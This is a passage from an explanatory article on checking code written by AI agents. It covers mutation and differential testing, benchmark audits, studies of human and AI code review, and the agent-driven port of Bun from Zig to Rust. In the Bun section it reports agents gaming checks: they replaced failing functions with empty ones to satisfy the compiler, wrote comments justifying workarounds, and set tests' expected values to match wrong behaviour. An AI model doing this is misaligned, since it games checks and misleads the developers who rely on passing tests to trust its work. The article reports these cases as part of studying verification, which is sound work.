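With `range(1, 5)` the loop counts from 1 to 4 instead of from 0 to 3. Nothing uses the count, so the helper behaves as before. That leaves four detectable mutants. The test detects one of them, so its mutation score is 25%, although its line coverage is 100%.

Three more checks would raise the score to 100%: a case in which three calls time out before one succeeds, a check on the account that the mock receives, and a check on the length of the pause. The order would still arrive twice because the patch lacks the unique key, and mutants only alter existing code. A high score therefore shows that the tests would detect many changes to the code as written, but that code can still be wrong.

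No tool can always determine which mutants a test could detect, for the same reason that no analyser is right about every program. Charoosaei and colleagues therefore had a model try to write a test that distinguished each mutant from the original code, and kept only the mutants for which an attempt succeeded.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of ACH, a Meta system that uses mutants to guide a language model in writing tests. The trial targeted faults in Android code that could affect users' privacy, and ACH produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests and judged 36% relevant to privacy. The acceptance rate does not measure how many real faults the tests will catch.

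### Comparing the old version with the new

*Differential testing* runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares what they do. Nobody has to write expected results, because the old version supplies them. But most changes are supposed to alter what the program does, so a difference may be intended.

One way to handle this is to divide the inputs. The shop's task concerns slow replies. When the warehouse answers promptly, both versions should send the same requests, and any difference is suspect. When it answers late, the developer has to compare each difference with the task. Suppose that both versions export one order to the fake warehouse, which records it and replies too late to the first request:

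| What the comparison records | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1 | 2 |
| Result of the export | No reply | Accepted |
| Orders in the warehouse's books | 1 | 2 |

The developer wanted the extra request and the better result, so would approve both differences, but nobody wanted a second order in the books. If the comparison recorded only requests and results, every difference would look intended and the fault would go unnoticed.

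Meta has tried a related approach on changes that engineers had just submitted. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes *hardening tests*, which guard against later regressions, from *catching tests*, which expose bugs in the change at hand. A catching test for a regression passes on the old version and fails on the new one. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that generates such tests in four steps:

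1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and lists mistakes that somebody pursuing that purpose might make.
2. The system writes each mistake into the old version as a mutant.
3. It generates tests that pass on the old version and fail on a mutant.
4. It runs these tests on the submitted change and collects the ones that fail.

About 6.4% of the resulting tests failed on the submitted change, compared with at most 2.0% of tests that Meta's older tools generated without reference to the change. Many such failures were false alarms, often because the model had written a faulty mock. Automated filters discarded the least promising failures and cut human reviewers' work by about 70%.

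Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, Becker and colleagues contacted 41 engineers about behaviour that had changed. They began by describing the difference without showing a test, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other engineers needed a few minutes at most to dismiss the question. The system examined only changes that another model had flagged as risky, and the results don't show how many bugs it missed.

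In the shop example, the developer's answer would depend on how the question is worded. The developer would say yes if asked whether the helper should now send a second request after a timeout, but no if asked whether the warehouse should now hold two copies of the order.

Software can also do some of this sorting. *Testora* (2025) presents a tool that generates tests for a pull request, runs them on the code before and after the change, and uses the request's written description to classify each difference as intended or unintended. The tool found 19 real problems in open-source projects and took 12.3 minutes of computing time per request. A vague description gives it little information for classifying the differences.

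### What DeepDiff adds for security patches

Security patches suit differential testing because their intended effect is narrow. The patched program should no longer crash on the reported input, and it should treat other inputs as before. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses this expectation to check patches meant to fix memory errors in C and C++ programs.

One of their examples comes from OpenSC, software for smart cards. A function converts a name into a number and uses the number as a position in a table. If the number is too large, the program writes outside the table. The developers fixed this by rejecting such numbers. An incorrect patch tested the result of the conversion the wrong way round, so it rejected every name that converted successfully. The patch compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the reported crash, but it made the function useless. DeepDiff can expose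 this with any valid name, because the old program creates a file for it and the patched program rejects it.

DeepDiff needs inputs that reach the changed code without crashing the old program. One AI agent reads both versions and describes inputs that might make them behave differently. A second agent turns those descriptions into runnable inputs. DeepDiff records every value that the changed function writes in each version and compares the two records. It ignores differences that arise by chance, such as those in memory addresses.

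Sarker and Lahiri tested this on 251 incorrect patches and 134 correct ones. Running the patched programs on the same inputs and looking only for new crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing the patched programs with the old ones caught 64%, but raised false alarms on 18% of the correct patches. When the agent only read the code, without running anything, the approach caught 79%, with false alarms on 19%. Inputs generated without a language model exposed only 10% of the incorrect patches.

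Whether a team can tolerate these false alarms depends on how many of its patches are wrong. If 10 out of 100 patches were wrong, DeepDiff would flag about six of them (64%) and about 16 of the 90 correct ones (18%), so most of its warnings would be about correct patches. Requiring stronger evidence of a visible difference reduced the false alarm rate to 13% and still caught 62% of the incorrect patches.

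Some false alarms come from behaviour changes that the developers intended. Another OpenSC patch fixed a crash and also made the program stop on an error it had previously ignored. The old version is a poor oracle in that case because its behaviour was wrong in a way nobody had reported.

Sarker and Lahiri made the incorrect patches by altering correct ones, for instance by reversing a condition, and all the bugs could be fixed within a single function. Real mistakes by agents may be harder to find. DeepDiff also records only what happens inside the changed function, so it would not record a second order created in another company's database.

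### What happens when tests are the only judge

Benchmarks for coding agents usually accept a patch if it passes a fixed set of tests. Audits show that these tests reject some correct patches and accept some incomplete ones.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one Pylint task import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem under another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description.

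OpenAI chose tasks that models tended to fail, so the share of flawed tasks among all 500 is probably lower. The flawed tasks found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some original solutions or task descriptions, so a pass may partly reflect memory.

OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Many of these again have tests that are too strict, but others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass. Human reviewers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents with a final human judgement put the figure at 4.1%.

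Project maintainers require more of a change than a test suite checks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI models for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch. METR estimates that they would have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

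This estimate accounts for how strict the maintainers were. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate.

The maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style, which has little to do with safety. Others passed the tests but didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, and the models got one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models might do better.

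METR also had maintainers look at patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers considered a rejected patch valid for only one of them. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests reject correct work more often. The two results are compatible because METR's check was small and OpenAI had picked the tasks most likely to have faulty tests.

### Regressions over months of changes

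A benchmark that tests one patch at a time can't show whether an agent keeps a program working over many changes. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers longer periods. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project and targets a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and another agent edits the code to meet them.

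Of the 20 models tested, most completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. This measure is strict, because a single test that stops passing in any round counts against the whole task, even if the agent fixes it later. Twelve models caused regressions more often in later rounds, which Chen and colleagues attribute to trial and error on the harder requirements left at the end. The results date from March 2026. A company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones on the benchmark's overall measure, so today's models probably do better.

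SWE-CI also includes only regressions that its tests could detect, and those tests came from the projects' real history. In practice, agents add their own tests as a program grows. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated this by letting planted faults accumulate in one codebase over successive pull requests, along with generated tests that enforced them. By the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults, while tests written by the projects' developers detected only 14% to 30%.

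## What do human and AI reviewers catch?

The tests for the order export use one worker and one customer. A reviewer can ask what happens with twenty workers, or with a customer who alters the request. Studies of code review suggest that reviewers often don't ask these questions, and the reasons apply to AI reviewers too.

### Human review before coding agents

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described the formal inspection, a meeting in which a small team with assigned roles works through code. He reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). The meetings took a lot of time, and most teams now use a lighter form of review, in which one or more colleagues read the change on their own and leave comments.

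Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, examined this lighter form of code review at Microsoft in 2012. They watched 17 developers review code, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, but only a small share of the comments concerned defects, mostly minor errors in low-level logic. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code around the team and produced alternative solutions. Reviewers struggled most to understand the change and its context, and their tools helped little with this.

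Review comments show only the faults reviewers found, so some researchers plant faults in the code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, review a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. Some received a version that put a user's text straight into a database query. This allows *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field. The others received a version that let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days and so be paid for them.

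Participants could find either fault from the code they were shown, but they found the SQL injection far more often. SQL injection is a well-known attack with a recognisable pattern, whereas reviewers had to work out the negative-number attack themselves. Braz and colleagues then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Many who had missed it now found it, but 60 people still didn't.

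The shop's `request.account_id` is similar to the negative number of days. The line looks ordinary, and a reviewer notices the danger only by imagining a customer who edits the request.

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 code review comments from two large projects, OpenSSL and PHP, and found that reviewers had at least once raised security concerns about 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. That count doesn't show how many instances of these weaknesses reviewers let through.

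### What a diff leaves out

Reviewers usually work from a *diff*, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. The diff for the order-export patch contains the new helper, the lines removed from the nightly job, and the new call at the web endpoint. A careful reader could find the account fault by comparing the two callers.

The other two faults depend on facts that the diff doesn't contain. The number of workers is a deployment setting, which the patch doesn't touch. The shop's logs record how often the warehouse replies late, and only the warehouse's software determines what happens to a repeated order. A diff also omits callers that the change should have updated but didn't, such as `replay_failed` in the later patch.

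In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,800 bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed to the pull requests that introduced them. In open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 22.8% in two very large private repositories at one company. Finding the rest required knowing the project, looking at other files, or running the program. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed substantially but not perfectly with human labels on a sample.

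### More pull requests and fewer human comments

Checking these other places takes time, and reviewers have less time per change when agents write the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

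| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many requests without comment.

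The company's usual quality measures barely reflected this. Developers merged a slightly smaller share of pull requests, and a slightly smaller share were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change. In the two weeks after an AI-written request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, because developers would have been undoing agents' code if it had regularly broken the product within days.

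Slower or less visible harm could leave the revert rate unchanged. Before anyone reverts a change, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to that change, and choose to undo it instead of repairing it. In the shop, a customer who receives two parcels might complain to support staff, who would refund one. A developer who eventually found the cause would probably keep the retries and add the missing key in a new pull request.

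The revert rate can fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times, so reverts made up a smaller share of pull requests. The merge rate is even less informative about quality because it depends on how strict reviewers are, and human review had become lighter. These figures come from a single company that set no limits on spending on AI tools.

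Evidence from public repositories is less consistent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

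*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to weighting across 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of non-AI requests, and the rate for AI requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor.

### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers don't reject agents' changes just because an agent wrote them, according to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, who surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Their willingness to review such a change depends on five things:

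- a limited scope
- reasons that refer to the project
- evidence beyond the automatic build and tests
- a contributor who answers questions
- a named person who will look after the code once it is merged

Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the work that reviewers have to do themselves when a code change comes without an explanation of why it is correct. Even a correct change can leave them with a lot of this work.

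*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers. The developers wanted warnings about quality while the code was being written, not at the end. They also wanted AI tools to show where their output came from and how uncertain it was, and to have explicit limits on what they may do and access.

A useful description of the order export patch would include three facts: the helper now also serves a web endpoint, the tests used only a mock, and the retry is safe only if the warehouse ignores repeated orders. The reviewer could then have checked how the warehouse handles repeated orders. But the agent could have included that last fact only if it had recognised its own assumption, and it probably had not. A developer responsible for the patch could ask the agent to list every assumption about outside services.

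Agarwal and colleagues propose a broader theory based on 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads. They suggest that AI by itself makes software neither better nor worse, and that the outcome depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work. They offer these as hypotheses to test, since blogs and forums overrepresent enthusiasts and companies with something to sell. Surveys are similarly limited because they record what reviewers want, but not whether reviewers who get it catch more faults.

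### How AI review works

AI review tries to make up for the shortage of human attention with a second instance of a language model:

1. The team starts a new session that doesn't contain the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code.
2. The reviewing model receives the diff and the description of the change, and usually access to the repository.
3. Its instructions tell it to look for faults and rank them by severity.
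4. A person or the coding agent checks the findings and corrects the code.

The separate session matters because the first conversation may contain a mistaken assumption, such as the shop agent's belief that no reply meant no order. A model that continues that conversation may treat the assumption as settled, while one that starts from the diff has a chance to question it.

To measure what such reviewers find, Yang and colleagues turned their 1,800 bugs into a benchmark, CRBugBench. Human reviewers had caught about half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged, and developers found the others afterwards. The AI reviewer receives the repository as it was at the time and isn't told that there is a bug. Three language models then decide by majority vote whether any of its findings matches the known bug.

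The best model, Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. It found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that humans had missed. Reviews took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7% of the known bugs, so older results are a poor guide to current models.

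On the company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the diff. In the open-source tasks, the odds of detecting a bug were about 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff, after adjusting for other features of the bug and the change. Larger changes and changes that mixed several kinds of file were harder to review.

Across the models that Yang and colleagues examined, the AI reviewer opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The models mostly read and searched, and ran code in about 8% of their steps. Some of the extra bugs Opus 5 found came from running code. In one task, it ran a program on nine archived web pages and found that the program worked for only two.

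Other benchmarks give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 584 pull requests with known defects. The strongest systems detected about a third of them, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports about 40% for a group of tools that includes Claude Code and Codex. The benchmarks differ in their models, bugs and measures of success, so a team can't use any of these percentages as an estimate for its own code.

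### False alarms in AI review

These detection rates don't show how many findings are wrong. In CRBugBench, a review by Opus 5 contained about six findings on average, and at most one could match the known bug. The others might be unrecorded bugs, matters of taste, or mistakes, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them. According to *CR-Bench* (2026), a reviewer that reports only what it is sure of misses serious faults, while one that reports everything wastes developers' time.

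Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study by Cihan and colleagues of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. Yang and colleagues and Kamalı and colleagues both cite a controlled study that gave AI-written reviews to expert developers. The reviews helped them find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. These studies used older models, so the share of useless comments may have fallen since.

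### Five models review their own code

The problems a model finds also depend heavily on what it is asked. *The Bug That Shipped*, a blog post by Vagabond Research, describes an experiment with five models and ten common ways code fails in production, with more than 3,000 trials. Each model was first asked to write an ordinary piece of code, such as a function that retries a failed request. The experimenter then asked the model to review its own code, and separately asked it what would happen in a particular situation.

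In the open reviews, the models found 13% of the critical failures caused by how code is deployed. When the experimenter asked directly about the situation, the models explained the failure every time.

One of the ten cases resembles the order export. The models wrote a retry function that waits longer after each failure, but every client waits the same length of time, so after an outage the clients retry in waves and overload the service again. Depending on the model, 4% to 63% of the open reviews mentioned this. All the models described the waves when asked what happens if 1,000 clients call at once, and suggested adding a random element to the wait, known as *jitter*.

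The models did worse on a scheduler for recurring tasks. If a company runs two copies of the program, both carry out every task, so customers may pay twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this in an open review, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. In a third case, the code loaded an entire database table into memory, but the model's review praised it for reading one row at a time.

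The experiment has weaknesses. Nobody has peer-reviewed it, and the same person chose the failures and wrote the questions. The code samples were short and came without a repository, so the models could not check deployment settings. The models also reviewed their own work in the same session, so the result may not hold for a separate reviewer that starts from the diff.

The 100% figure shows that the model can explain the failure when asked about 1,000 simultaneous clients, but that question already points to the condition that causes it. The figure doesn't show whether the model would have thought of the failure on its own. Such a question might also prompt warnings about sound code, and without a false-alarm rate we can't tell how well the question separates good code from bad.

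Still, the direction of the result is plausible. Braz and colleagues saw the same thing in people, many of whom found a vulnerability only after someone told them there was one.

In the order export, suppose that 20 workers time out within the same second. Each pauses for exactly 30 seconds, so the warehouse then receives 20 repeated calls within one second. If each worker instead waited for a random time between 15 and 45 seconds, the same calls would arrive over half a minute, at less than one per second on average. The correction takes one line:

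```python
pause(random.uniform(15, 45))         # instead of pause(30)
```

An open-ended review of the patch might well find that the helper returns nothing after four timeouts, because the fault is visible in the code. To get an answer about the burst, the developer should ask what happens when all the workers time out together, and either say how many workers there are or let the model read the deployment settings.

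A team can keep a list of questions for the reviewer to answer on every change, such as what happens if the code runs twice or in many copies at once, if a stranger calls it, or if the table has 500 million rows. The list covers only failures that somebody has already thought of, but it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the reviewer's initiative.

### Would more AI reviewers be enough?

If one AI reviewer misses a third of the bugs, a team could run several. This works well when reviewers make their mistakes independently. If three independent reviewers each find 49% of the bugs, the chance that all three miss a given bug is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%, so together they would find about 87%.

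Yang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which by itself found 49.0% of the bugs that developers had discovered after merging. In every setup with several reviews, another agent combined them into one report.

| Arrangement | Bugs in the top five findings | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 49.0% | $2.03 |
| Three reviews by the same model | 53.6% | $7.48 |
| Five reviews by the same model | 53.6% | $11.47 |
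| Three reviews by different models | 52.8% | $6.91 |
| One review with an instruction to be more comprehensive | 54.0% | $1.81 |

Three reviewers fell far short of 87%, whether they were the same model or different ones. The combining agent may have dropped some correct findings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reviewers missing the same bugs. But much of the shortfall most likely occurred because bugs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others too. Improving the instruction helped as much as adding two or four reviews, at a fraction of the cost.

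Some blind spots come from material that all the reviewers read. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behavior, which the code didn't implement. Reviewing in a separate session doesn't protect against this, since the reviewer still reads the author's mistaken belief in the description. A team could have one reviewer work without the description and comments, but that reviewer would know less about what the change is for.

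Models may also share errors because they learned from similar data. For this reason, Choudhuri and colleagues used models from three companies to analyse their survey, and treated agreement between models from different companies as stronger evidence than agreement between models from the same company.

The Vagabond experiment gives some support for mixing models. Codex-5.3 was the best at finding synchronised retries, at 63%, but the worst on a problem with database connections. Claude Opus 4.6 found 99% of the faults in a case about simultaneous threads but only 4% of the synchronised retries. Using both would have covered more cases. For the duplicated scheduled tasks, however, one open review from each of the five models would have found the fault only about 8% of the time, because four of them never found it.

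A maintainer of SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring tool, also favours a mixture of reviewers. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* describes how he changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks with Claude Code as the main author. Gemini reviewed the logic and concurrency, and Codex checked the tests. Codex caught cases in which Claude had set a test's expected value to match the program's wrong behaviour, the problem that Charoosaei and colleagues measured. The maintainer himself decided which parts of the system had to stay the same, and he compared the old and new versions on more than 1,290 expressions. This is one maintainer's account, and it doesn't count what the reviewers missed.

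People and models seem to miss different things. In CRBugBench, human reviewers were better than the models at finding maintainability problems and worse at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. Yang and colleagues calculate that humans and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That number depends partly on how they built the benchmark. They included only bugs that some person eventually found, and they credited humans with every bug caught before merging. They recommend leaving review entirely to AI only for small changes with minor consequences.

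The order export isn't such a change, because it sends goods and handles customers' accounts. A human reviewer who has dealt with double deliveries would help more here than a fourth model. The shop would still have to ask the warehouse how it treats repeated orders, or send the same order twice to a test account and see how many arrive.

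## What did each check catch and miss when agents rewrote whole programs?

In May 2026, a change far larger than the order export went through all of these checks. Jarred Sumner had Claude agents translate Bun, which he created, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, installs their packages and runs their tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and that the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once. It cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

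Sumner has a conflict of interest because he works for Anthropic, which sells the agent and bought Bun in December 2025. He also used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. But he describes the mistakes in unusual detail.

Bun's developers wanted to move from Zig to Rust because they kept fixing memory errors, where the program used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. JavaScript releases unused memory automatically, whereas Zig leaves this to the programmer, and Bun has to handle both. The developers wanted Rust's compiler to rule out as many of these errors as possible, and otherwise wanted to keep Bun's architecture and behaviour the same.

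### Translation rules

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then went through every field of every data structure to work out how long the value it refers to must stay valid. Rust requires that information in its types, but much of the Zig code left it implicit. Two other agents reviewed each proposed lifetime.

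In a guide to such migrations, Anthropic (2026) describes how Sumner tested the rules. One agent translated three files according to the rules, and another translated the same files the way an experienced Rust programmer would. A third compared the results and wrote new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files.

The guide's main advice is to correct the process that produced a fault rather than the faulty code. If reviewers find the same mistake in many files, the developer adds a sentence to the rules and has the agents translate those files again. This repairs many files at once, but a wrong rule spreads errors just as widely.

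The rules didn't cover how agents should share a repository. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside uncommitted edits, another restored them, and a third discarded everything uncommitted. Sumner stopped the run and banned commands that do any of these things. Reviewing the finished code would not have revealed this problem, because it came from what the agents did while working.

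### A pipe closed too early

Each agent that wrote code had at least two reviewers, also Claude, working in separate sessions. Their only job was to find reasons why the code was wrong. One of the faults they found involved a pipe, a channel that carries data between Bun and another program. Bun was closing it through libuv, a library written in C. In simplified form, the code was:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
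    pipe.close(on_pipe_close);   // libuv keeps the pipe's address
}                                // Rust releases the pipe's memory
```

The fault unfolds in four steps:

1. The call to `close` gives libuv the pipe's address and the name of a function to run afterwards. It returns before libuv has finished closing the pipe.
2. The block ends. The variable `pipe` owns the memory and is now out of use, so Rust releases the memory.
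3. A moment later libuv continues with the closing and uses the address it kept. That memory may already hold something else.
4. Libuv runs `on_pipe_close`, which releases the same memory a second time.

This is the kind of error that Bun's developers hoped to eliminate, but the code compiled. The borrow checker tracks references within Rust code, but libuv keeps a raw address in C code that the Rust compiler doesn't examine. The compiler therefore can't detect that libuv still needs the pipe after `close` returns.

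The fix is `Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close)`, which stops Rust from freeing the memory automatically, so only `on_pipe_close` frees it. A stricter wrapper could have prevented the bug by making `close` take ownership of the pipe, because the calling code would then have had nothing left to free.

The reviewer had only the diff, which doesn't show that libuv closes pipes after a delay. That fact must have come from the model's training data, since libuv is public and widely used.

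Sumner presents three faults that reviewers caught and says there were many more, but he gives no total and no false alarm rate. Two reviewers read every line before an agent committed it, so both probably missed the faults that surfaced after the merge.

### What the compiler prevented

Sumner kept the compiler out of the translation stage because it was slow. The agents then resolved circular dependencies between parts of the program and ran the compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors. They divided the errors among themselves, and two reviewers again checked each set of corrections.

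Some agents, told to get the code to compile, replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. The compiler accepted these because an empty function is valid code. Other agents wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that both habits disappeared within a few hours.

In safe Rust, the compiler prevents a program from using memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice. It doesn't prevent leaks, which are memory that a program never releases, but Rust's automatic clean-up makes them less likely. Bun's developers also extended a leak-detection tool and fixed every leak it found. After building the same 60-module project 2,000 times in one process, the old version of Bun was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new version 609 MB.

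About 4% of the Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks, which the compiler can't fully check. Most of these blocks are one line long, often a call to a C library or a pointer from C++. The compiler's checks don't prove that the other 96% is free of memory errors, because code in an `unsafe` block can break the guarantees that safe code relies on. Suppose a function holds a reference that allows it to change an object. Safe Rust guarantees that no other code can touch the object while the function is using that reference, so the compiler may reuse a copy of a value instead of reading it again. In Bun, the function may call JavaScript code that changes the same object through a pointer created in an `unsafe` block. The function can then continue with an outdated copy, even if every line of it is safe Rust.

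This seems to have happened. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026) reports that an audit during the port confirmed 23 such errors in the compiled machine code, and that one was still there after the merge. AI agents assembled part of that analysis, so its claims still need checking against the project's records. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, a blog post, reports that the day after the merge somebody opened an issue because the code failed a check by Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust. Sumner says that Miri now checks a growing part of the code automatically.

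The 4% is still useful to know because reviewers can search for the marker to find the places that need special care, which they couldn't do in the old Zig code. But Bun also contains a lot of C++, including the engine that executes JavaScript, and Rust's compiler guarantees nothing about any of that code.

### The whole suite passes

The next check was a *smoke test*, a brief run to see whether a program works at all. The agents tried to get Bun to print its version number. At first the pieces failed to link into one program, and then the program crashed at startup. The agents worked through Bun's other commands in the same way, using each crash report as the next task.

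After that they could run Bun's test suite, which was written in TypeScript and could therefore test either the Zig or the Rust version. At first 972 test files had failures, and two days later only 23 did. On 14 May the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On Debian Linux alone it had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the change.

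On Hacker News, the user xiphias2 objected that the port had made failing tests pass by changing the tests. Sumner, posting as Jarred, denied this. The merge had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, but he said it did not delete any test files, skip any existing tests or remove any assertions from them.

The most suspicious-looking change is to tests that feed deeply nested data to a parser, the part of Bun that reads structured text. The parser should report an error instead of crashing when it runs out of stack, the memory that holds its unfinished function calls. The Rust version uses less stack per level, so it could read 25,000 levels without producing the expected error. Sumner raised the depth to 200,000. The test still checks what it was meant to check, so his defence is sound for this change. michaellady sees late edits like this one as a sign that the tests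 were adapting to the new code, but also lists a late commit that, according to its title, reverts test changes other than additions.

Sumner also said in the reply that the merge added five disabled tests to track known bugs in the port that the existing suite didn't cover. Bun therefore passed its entire suite even though its developers knew the port had bugs.

No second person had to approve the result. michaellady found no approving human review on pull request 30412, and *Bun 1.4* names two bots as the reviewers. Sumner read much of the code himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. He had also written the original, so he had what Naur called the theory of the program. According to michaellady, the developers deleted the port's internal audits from the repository shortly before the merge, which makes it harder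 for anyone else to retrace the checks.

### Why the tests missed the regressions

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the developers knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Sumner explains four of them. He doesn't say why the tests missed them, but his descriptions suggest several reasons.

One regression depended on the kind of build. Developers often work with a debug build, which contains extra checks, while users receive a faster release build. The Rust code contained a line like this:

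```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The assertion is meant to check a result, but its call to `insert_stale` also adds a file to a list that Bun needs later. Zig's `assert` always makes the call, while Rust drops this whole line from release builds, so the file never reaches the list. As a result, pages in some React projects stopped updating correctly after a developer edited a file. No test on a debug build could have found this bug, and a test on a release build would have needed a project of that kind.

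Two others appeared only with unusual inputs. UTF-16 text comes in two-byte units. If a file had an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last one, but the new version crashed. Tests with well-formed text never reach this case.

The other input was a project with a very large number of file names. Bun stores long names in a list that grows in blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig version, but an agent had set the size to 64 as a temporary measure. This reduced the limit from about 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. There was also a counting error near the limit, which the agents had copied from the Zig version. Rust's bounds check stopped the program before it could write outside the list. The Zig build would have left that check out on macOS and Linux.

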